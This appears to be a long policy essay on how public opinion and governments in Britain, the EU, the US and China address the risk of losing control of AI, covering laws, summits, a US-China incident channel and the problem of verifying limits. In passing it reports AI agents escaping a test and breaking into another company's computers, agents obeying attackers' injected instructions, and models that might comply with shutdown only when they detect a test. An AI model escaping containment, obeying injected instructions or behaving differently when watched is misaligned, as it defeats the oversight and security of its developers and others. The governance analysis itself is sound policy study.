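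A parliamentary committee found in November that this dependence was a serious weakness. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British policy. Several bear directly on loss of control:

- The government has no legal right to see a model before release.
- Britain has too few controls on how companies train, contain and internally use their models.
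- Companies don't have to report incidents.
- Nobody has the power to halt a dangerous model.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Officials reportedly fear that AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

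The EU's experience is the best evidence against Reynolds's argument. The large American companies kept selling their models in Europe after the AI Act became law, and most of them signed the Code. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain. Some companies have also released products later in the EU than elsewhere and blamed its rules. A British law could therefore reduce or delay access to models, but the risk would probably be smaller if the law resembled the AI Act, because companies already have to do most of the work of complying for the EU.

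### The US federal government

The Trump administration set out its policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which treats AI mainly as a race that the United States must win. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The plan recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, on the grounds that even developers don't fully understand how these systems work. It presents this lack of understanding mostly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. It doesn't discuss the possibility of humanity losing control of AI.

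A month earlier, the administration had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and asked it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Like AISI, it tests models under voluntary agreements. In September 2025, it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions from an attacker. When this happens, the owner loses control of the agent to another person.

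The administration has also tried to stop states from making their own rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump responded in December by issuing an executive order, in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and six months later states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

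Only Congress can directly override the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would do so for three years. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

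By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Public alarm that month led Sanders and Casar to propose a pause, but it did not lead to a federal law on frontier AI.

The November midterms gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this could lead to a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. The president can still veto any bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats can call executives to testify without his consent, so hearings and investigations are likely to come before laws.

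### California and New York

The American laws that deal with loss of control are state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one possible cause.

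SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the company addresses the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. California's law is clearer than the AI Act about internal use.

Its rules on reporting incidents are narrower. A company must tell the state about a loss of control that causes death or injury, or about a model that deceives its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. It might not have to report an agent that escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv.

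New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to resemble California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York will also set up an office to oversee frontier developers.

| Jurisdiction | Main duty or practice on loss of control | Models still in development or internal use | Maximum penalty |
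|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers must assess and reduce the risk | Disputed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by AISI | Only if the developer agrees | None |
| US federal government | Voluntary testing by CAISI, mainly for other risks | Only if the developer agrees | None |
| California | Large developers must publish a framework and report certain incidents | Internal use covered | $1 million per violation |
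| New York (from January 2027) | Similar to California, with faster reporting | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The fines in California and New York are tiny for the companies they apply to. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of $20 billion in annual revenue. The laws rely more on publicity, since journalists, investors and opponents in court can use a company's breach of its own published framework against it.

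### How closely policy follows opinion

EU policy matches the views Europeans report to researchers more closely than US federal policy matches those Americans report. The conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg supports this comparison. But the AI Act can't be a response to fear of losing control, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models later. If Europeans didn't demand these rules, politicians may feel free to weaken them.

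The omnibus shows that European governments also fear falling behind. Its supporters wanted to spare European companies costs that competitors elsewhere don't face. We can't tell how many Europeans share this fear, because the available surveys don't cover the choice between safety and keeping up with the United States and China. Many people on the continent have no clear view of AI's merits, so they may not have a settled view of this trade-off either.

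The AI Act matches public concern about gradual loss of control less well than its reputation suggests. People in all five EU countries surveyed by Jungherr and colleagues tended to fear losing control as AI takes over decisions, but the omnibus postponed the rules that would keep a person in charge of such decisions. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) raises a question that is harder to answer for a rejected job applicant than for someone worried about a rogue model.

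Britain has the widest gap between policy and opinion in Europe. The British were the most worried of the nine publics about losing control over their lives, yet their government has no law on frontier AI and doesn't want one. In the conjoint experiment, Britons preferred international rules to national ones, which fits Reynolds's view that no country can regulate frontier AI alone. But they were choosing between two kinds of rules, so the experiment doesn't show that they would rather have no rules while they wait for an international agreement.

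In the United States, most adults want the government to prioritise human control of AI and think development is too fast, but the president opposes slowing it down. The clearest reason he can do this is that few Americans rank AI among their most important issues. Smith writes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, so the Democrats' victory is poor evidence that voters wanted stricter AI rules, especially as Americans trusted the two parties on AI about equally.

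The mismatch between public opinion and federal policy is also less serious than it looks, because AI is a low priority for voters. A voter who wants AI regulated but cares more about prices may be fairly content with a government that lowers prices and leaves AI alone. Americans are also divided on whether to accept greater safety if it means falling behind other countries. Federal policy is far from the majority view on whether to regulate AI, but much closer to a large minority's view on competing with other countries.

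State action narrows the gap further. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so its law affects how they treat models that people use everywhere. But the state laws fall well short of what voters told the AI Policy Institute they wanted. SB 53 does not require developers to guarantee an off switch, or to prove that smarter-than-human AI can be controlled before they build it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

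A federal standard could strengthen or weaken American policy on loss of control. Under the June draft, auditors would examine the leading developers twice a year, which neither state requires, but the states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. If Congress suspended that power without requiring strong audits, Americans would have less protection against loss of control than California already provides.

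## What governments have agreed since 2023

No country's laws can stop a model developed abroad from escaping human control, so governments have also sought agreements with one another. Since 2023 they have issued many joint statements about AI risk, tested a few models together and announced an alert channel between the United States and China. They have not agreed on any limit on AI development that would let each side verify the other's compliance.

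These outcomes commit governments to very different degrees:

- A declaration records what governments believe or intend. Ignoring it costs little, because it rarely defines what would count as a breach.
- A hotline gives governments a way to warn each other. It helps only if the side with the bad news decides to share it.
- In a shared test, officials from two or more countries examine the same model, or run the same test on different models, and compare results. They don't have to rely on the developer's own account.
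- A verifiable limit sets a precise ceiling and lets each side check the other. In the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia each accepted a ceiling of 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and up to 18 inspections a year.

| Step | Who accepted it | Human control | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US, China and the UK, and the EU | Names "issues of control" as a source of serious harm | Declaration |
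| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Names models that evade human oversight as a severe risk | Declaration |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including China's Zhipu AI | No development or release if severe risks stay above the company's own threshold | Declaration, by companies |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | US and China | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration |
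| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or UK | Nothing specific | Declaration |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Scientific advice and discussion | Closest to a declaration |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK | Nothing specific | Declaration |
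| Washington summit, September 2026 | US and China | Talks on risks and a channel for AI incidents | Hotline, not yet shown to work |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | US and China, according to the US | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Declaration, reported by one side |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, over the objections of some British politicians. In the summit's declaration, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named misuse and unintended problems of control as possible causes. They promised to study the risks and meet again, but did not agree to any restrictions. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, that covers loss of control.

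Six months later in Seoul, ministers described the danger more specifically, listing deception, evading safeguards, and models that copy themselves or adapt "without explicit human approval or permission". Chinese and Western scientists had used almost the same words at their meeting in Beijing that March. The similarity suggests that the scientists influenced the ministers, although China did not sign the Seoul statement.

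The companies' commitments in Seoul include a promise to stop, which makes them look stricter than the ministers' statement, but each company decides which risks are intolerable and whether its safeguards are good enough. A company can therefore keep the promise by setting a threshold its models are unlikely to reach. The commitments still led most of the companies to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 now call for similar documents from developers.

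Countries at the Seoul summit also started a network of government AI safety institutes, which has since run joint testing exercises. In late 2024 the American and British institutes together tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Governments have gone no further than these joint tests. The tests required the companies' consent, and neither institute could block a release. China doesn't belong to the network, so the United States and China, which develop the most powerful models, have never publicly tested one together.

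### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to have their officials discuss AI. The officials met for one day in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

The two presidents had more success in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

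The statement covers only the final decision. Suppose early-warning software wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president who trusts it orders a nuclear strike. The president has kept to the statement because a human made the decision, even though the software in effect determined the outcome. The statement establishes a shared principle, but neither country could check the other's compliance without inspecting the computers that run its nuclear forces, which are among its best-kept secrets.

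### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, which contained no rule on loss of control. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The British government said the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

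The United States and Britain, which had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025, signed the one in New Delhi a year later. It called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary measures, so its long list of signatories reflects how little it required of them. The American delegation still opposed binding rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser.

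Earlier that month, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present accepted principles that included human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China both declined.

### The United Nations and China's proposal

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI every year but may not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other groups, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members.

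The panel could make later agreements easier by giving governments a common account of how close models are to escaping control. But its members have no right to inspect laboratories, so they depend on what developers publish.

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them, so it could hardly impose a limit on the leading AI powers against their will.

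Speaking in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested the city as its headquarters. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI. The offer may attract those countries because they have little say in the groups of rich states that discuss AI. But Li did not propose an inspectorate, and the organisation could not limit American models if the United States stayed out.

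### The Washington summit

The Trump administration raised AI with China through its trade talks. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The US kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) lists out-of-control (失控) AI agents among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to reach a common view.

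Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September for a summit with Trump. At its opening, he spoke of ensuring that AI's development "is always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

The first accounts of the summit's outcome appear to contradict later ones. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The institute last updated the article at 5.50 p.m. Washington time on the Friday. The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11.29 that night, and Xinhua published China's announcement, *China,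 U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), about six hours later.

Kelly and colleagues therefore wrote before either government had published the summit's results. They did mention the incident line, which American officials had announced as a plan before the leaders met. Their description is still partly right, because the two governments described the AI results in separate statements rather than in a treaty or a jointly signed text.

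ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match on substance. Each government announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. They differ in two details:

- The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government of an "AI Dialogue".
- The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026".

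The American name for the dialogue is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. It doesn't mean that the two countries agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government still used "AI" in its own statement.

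Chinese and US officials had already discussed AI in New York, which is why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the New York talks as candid and constructive. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first dialogue on AI between the two sides, although the two governments had met in Geneva two years earlier, under Biden.

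ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. The memorandum could matter for AI too, because soldiers may be the first to respond if an AI incident looks like an attack.

### How an alert would work

Suppose a Chinese company's model escapes during a test and breaks into the computers of an American power company. American officials could easily mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. A working channel might prevent that in four steps:

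1. The company discovers the escape and tells the Chinese government.
2. Chinese officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. They tell the American government which model escaped, how it behaves and which systems it may have reached.
4. American officials believe the warning, contain the model and don't retaliate.

Every step could fail. The company might hide the escape to protect its reputation. The Chinese government might stay silent because a warning would reveal a weakness in its best model. The Americans might suspect that the reported accident was a cover story for a deliberate attack. A warning from the United States to China could also fail because no federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to the government.

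The two governments have not announced what should trigger an alert. Berkowitz says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. For example, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the escape of OpenAI's agents in July would have qualified, since the company they broke into was also American. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had announced by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

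The agreements since 2023 do not specify which AI incidents governments must report to each other, or how soon. The United States and the Soviet Union settled both points for nuclear weapons in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. A comparable rule for AI would have to define when a model has escaped, which is harder than recognising a possible nuclear explosion. A model that copies one file to the wrong server has escaped in some sense, but if a government reported every such case, others would soon ignore its warnings.

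*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person close to China's negotiators who said that time had been very short in September, so China and the United States planned to take up specific questions in November. The article suggests that the governments should agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control; settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and with what consequences for failing to do so; and let more countries take part in discussions of AI governance.

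The last suggestion would also matter to Europe, because neither Britain nor the EU is a party to the channel. They would receive a warning about an escaped model only if the United States or China passed it on.

A hotline can also fail because one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The memorandum on military crises may reduce this risk, but governments are most likely to refuse a call when relations are worst, which is also when a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

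### How analysts judged it

Supporters of the summit valued the regular contact it might create. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could help stable relations outlast the leaders' personal friendship. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. These judgements covered the whole summit, including trade and military contacts, so they only indirectly support the AI results.

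Others doubted that the two countries would do much about AI itself. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts in the same article expected only modest steps, although some thought these could lead to closer diplomacy.

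*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that some experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both countries are vulnerable. It describes three obstacles: mistrust, the race to build the best models, and American accusations that China steals AI technology. The accusations are directly relevant to an alert system because a useful warning about an escaped model may include details of how that model works.

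The doubters are right that nothing agreed in Washington would make a dangerous model less likely. At best, the channel would limit the damage after one had escaped. But it goes further than any earlier AI agreement between the United States and China, because a working channel requires named officials, agreed procedures and some exchange of facts, none of which a declaration requires.

Earlier in September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced that they were slowing their development of AI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A limit on both countries would have addressed that worry, but neither president is known to have proposed one in Washington. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve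 American leadership.

### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

At the end of September, China described its AI dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). On 8 October, a reporter asked when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend, but the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge (华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*, 2026).

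Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose in New York on 10 November. He said Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". This would be less than a shared test, because each country would still examine its own models and keep the results to itself. It could be a step towards one, since officials can't compare results until they measure the same things.

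Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese account, republished by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". He also told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

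The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account does not mention this. If China confirms it, the agreement would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to armed force in general, and both countries would have accepted an idea close to one they had declined to sign up to in Spain.

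Bessent's description leaves the scope unclear, because he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A rule for every decision would ban a defence system that fires on incoming missiles without waiting for a person, while a rule for major actions would allow it. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switches the system on. This is the weakest kind of declaration because no text has been published.

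Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists UN reform, energy security, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk among the declaration's subjects, but not AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, and that Putin acknowledged the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

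It is doubtful whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session in Shenzhen. Five days later, a caption on Abiri's column in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December the two governments had apparently published no record of a session, list of reportable incidents or testing plan. They may have met in private, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange.

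Relations had also become more difficult. Three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected these controls and the changed politics in Washington to test the improvement in relations. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chips. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

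### What a verifiable limit would take

Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A common requirement would go beyond a hotline, but each government would still need to know that the other was enforcing it.

The easiest thing to check is probably the amount of computing used for training. Suppose both countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and typically achieves about 40% of that in training. The calculation is then:

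- Chip-seconds needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹
- Seconds in 90 days: about 7.8 × 10⁶
- Chips needed for a 90-day run: 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 32,000

At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the equipment, these chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A site that size is hard to hide, and inspectors could count its chips and examine its power use. They would still need to tell a banned training run from ordinary work such as answering users' questions. A developer could also spread the training over several sites or take longer over it, and as chips and training methods improved, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

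A limit on computing would not directly show whether humans can control a model. To check a rule that every model must obey a shutdown order, inspectors would have to test the model itself, and it might comply only because it had detected the test. They would also need access to unreleased models, which the United States and China both regard as strategic assets. The United States and Britain have done similar testing, but they are close allies and the models' developers had agreed to it. The United States and China have not yet announced what would count as an incident.

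## How public opinion can help or hinder an agreement

The United States and China have not agreed on any verifiable limit on AI, and public opinion could make such an agreement easier or harder to reach. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains abroad and must also win acceptance of the deal at home. It calls the set of deals that would win acceptance in a country its "win-set". Two governments can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

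People in each country can only accept or reject a deal, because any change would reopen talks with the other countries. They therefore compare the deal with having no agreement rather than with an ideal one. Someone who thinks unrestricted AI development is very dangerous will accept more kinds of deal than someone who is content with things as they are.

Acceptance at home can depend on organizations rather than voters. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. China's leadership would probably need the Communist Party, the security agencies and perhaps the large technology companies to accept a limit on AI.

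Putnam also distinguishes governments that break an agreement deliberately from those that can't keep it because people at home won't accept it. He calls the second case "involuntary defection", and fear of it can prevent a deal even when both leaders are sincere.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries can choose among six agreements on frontier AI, from the weakest to the strictest:

1. A channel for reporting incidents
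2. An exchange of testing methods
3. Shared tests of models before release
4. A ban on releasing models that fail those tests
5. A ceiling on the computing used for training
6. A halt to progress towards superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement of the strictest kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would gather its own evidence that the other was complying.

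Each country in the example has a strictest agreement it would accept. It also has a weakest one, because any deal requires concessions, such as on chip exports. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Country A accepts | Country B accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 | Nothing |
| Concern about AI rises in B | 3 to 5 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Each country then comes to distrust the other | 3 | 1 to 2 | Nothing |
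| Reliable inspections restore some trust | 3 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 3 |

Distrust makes each side less willing to accept strict limits, because a country that obeys while its rival cheats loses more under a strict rule than under a loose one. Distrust matters much less for an incident channel, because a country gives up little by having one even if the other side never uses it.

Rising concern helps only if it occurs in the right place. If people in A became worried enough to accept even a halt, A would accept agreements 3 to 6, but B would still accept nothing above 2. More concern in A would produce a deal only if people there became so afraid of having no agreement that they settled for a weaker one. It could also make them less willing to settle, if they came to see weak agreements as an excuse for doing nothing.

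Disagreement at home can also increase the number of deals that voters would approve. Suppose 45% of a country's voters would accept only shared tests, 45% would accept only a limit on computing power, and 10% would accept either. Each deal could then win 55% of the vote. If instead 90% would accept only the tests and 10% would accept either, the tests would have unanimous support, but the limit would fail with 10%.

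The US and Chinese governments have not said what they would accept beyond a dialogue and an incident channel, so nobody outside them can fill in the table with real numbers.

### Elections and parties

American policy often follows public opinion on issues that people care about. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro identified 357 substantial shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed afterwards, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closest for large shifts on prominent issues. AI is not yet a prominent issue for most voters, since only 6% put it among their two most important in mid-2026.

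*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) found that the wishes of people on middle incomes had almost no separate effect on US government policy once it accounted for those of high earners and organised interest groups. It used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. Critics reply that the rich and people on middle incomes agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. The two groups may differ more on AI, since better-off respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment favoured safety less strongly.

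*The opinion-policy nexus in Europe* (2019), by Anne Rasmussen, Stefanie Reher and Dimiter Toshkov, compared public opinion with policy on 20 issues in 31 European countries. It found that a country was more likely to have a policy if more of its people supported it. This kind of comparison can't fully establish whether politicians followed public opinion or shaped it.

European voters can also stop an agreement that their governments have already signed. In January 2012 the EU and 22 of its member states signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which critics feared would restrict the internet. Large protests followed, and in July the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39.

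In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but a later president can abandon it, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. Chinese negotiators could reasonably fear that a deal on AI would be abandoned too. But Putnam points out that a tight constraint at home can also help a negotiator. During talks on the Panama Canal, American officials resisted further concessions by warning the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

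More public attention can make a deal harder to reach. According to Putnam, it often brings in people who worry less about what happens if talks fail, as seems to have happened over the Panama Canal. A public fight over an AI treaty might draw in voters who dislike China more than they fear AI.

### Censorship and complaints in China

Chinese people can criticise their government online more freely than they can organise against it. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and then checked repeatedly whether each post had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from politically sensitive ones to a popular video game.

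Chinese censors mainly removed posts about events that could bring people together to act, even posts that supported the government. Harsh criticism of the state or its leaders did not make a post more likely to be removed. By that logic, a Chinese user could complain that AI is dangerous, but a popular campaign to pause its development would not last long.

The study uses data from 2011, before Xi Jinping became leader, and censorship has tightened since. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a later study of Chinese media, also argues that fear of collective action can't explain every decision to censor. Criticism of AI policy may therefore be riskier today than the earlier study suggests.

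Officials also respond to some complaints. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted requests for help with a welfare payment on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments, varying the message at random. One version was a plain request, another hinted at collective action, a third threatened to complain to higher officials, and a fourth described the writer as a loyal, long-standing Party member.

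About a third of the counties replied to the plain request. Either threat raised the response rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, while Party loyalty made no clear difference. The hint of collective action also made officials more likely to answer in public. Because the messages were assigned to counties at random, the threats must have caused the increase.

The experiment suggests that complaining to local officials is probably a much better way to bring worries about jobs to the leadership's attention than worries about loss of control over AI. Taxi drivers who lose work to robotaxis can complain to a city government and threaten to protest. Someone who fears that a future model will escape human control has no local official to complain to and no obvious group to join. However, the experiment measured only whether officials supplied information, and helping one person apply for welfare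 is much easier than changing national AI policy. No study has tested whether complaints about jobs reach the leadership more often than complaints about loss of control.

Experts have reached policymakers more directly than the public has. Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that concern about extreme AI risks grew first among China's leading scientists and later in top policy circles. Putnam found something similar when he studied the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. The deal was possible because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what foreigners were demanding. Chinese officials and scientists who worry about loss of control could play a similar part in AI talks, even if most of the public never shared their concern.

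### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s is one of the best-studied cases of public pressure on arms control. In 1979 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Fear of war helped the idea spread. In a September 1981 Gallup poll cited in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility. In 1982, 57% favoured an immediate freeze, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, and about a million people demonstrated in New York.

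President Ronald Reagan's White House set up a special group in 1982 to counter the nuclear freeze campaign's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI*, a history of the movement's dispute with Reagan over missile defence. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* recounts that Reagan accused "Soviet agents" of instigating the campaign, and that his administration lobbied hard against freeze resolutions in Congress.

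The campaign never won a freeze, but it led the two governments to talk sooner. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) examines internal debates and decisions under Reagan and earlier presidents. It concludes that the Reagan administration had wanted to rebuild its arsenal before negotiating, but public pressure made it start talks earlier and speed up work on its own proposals. Once serious negotiations began, protest had little influence on their details, though activists could later help a president win Senate approval.

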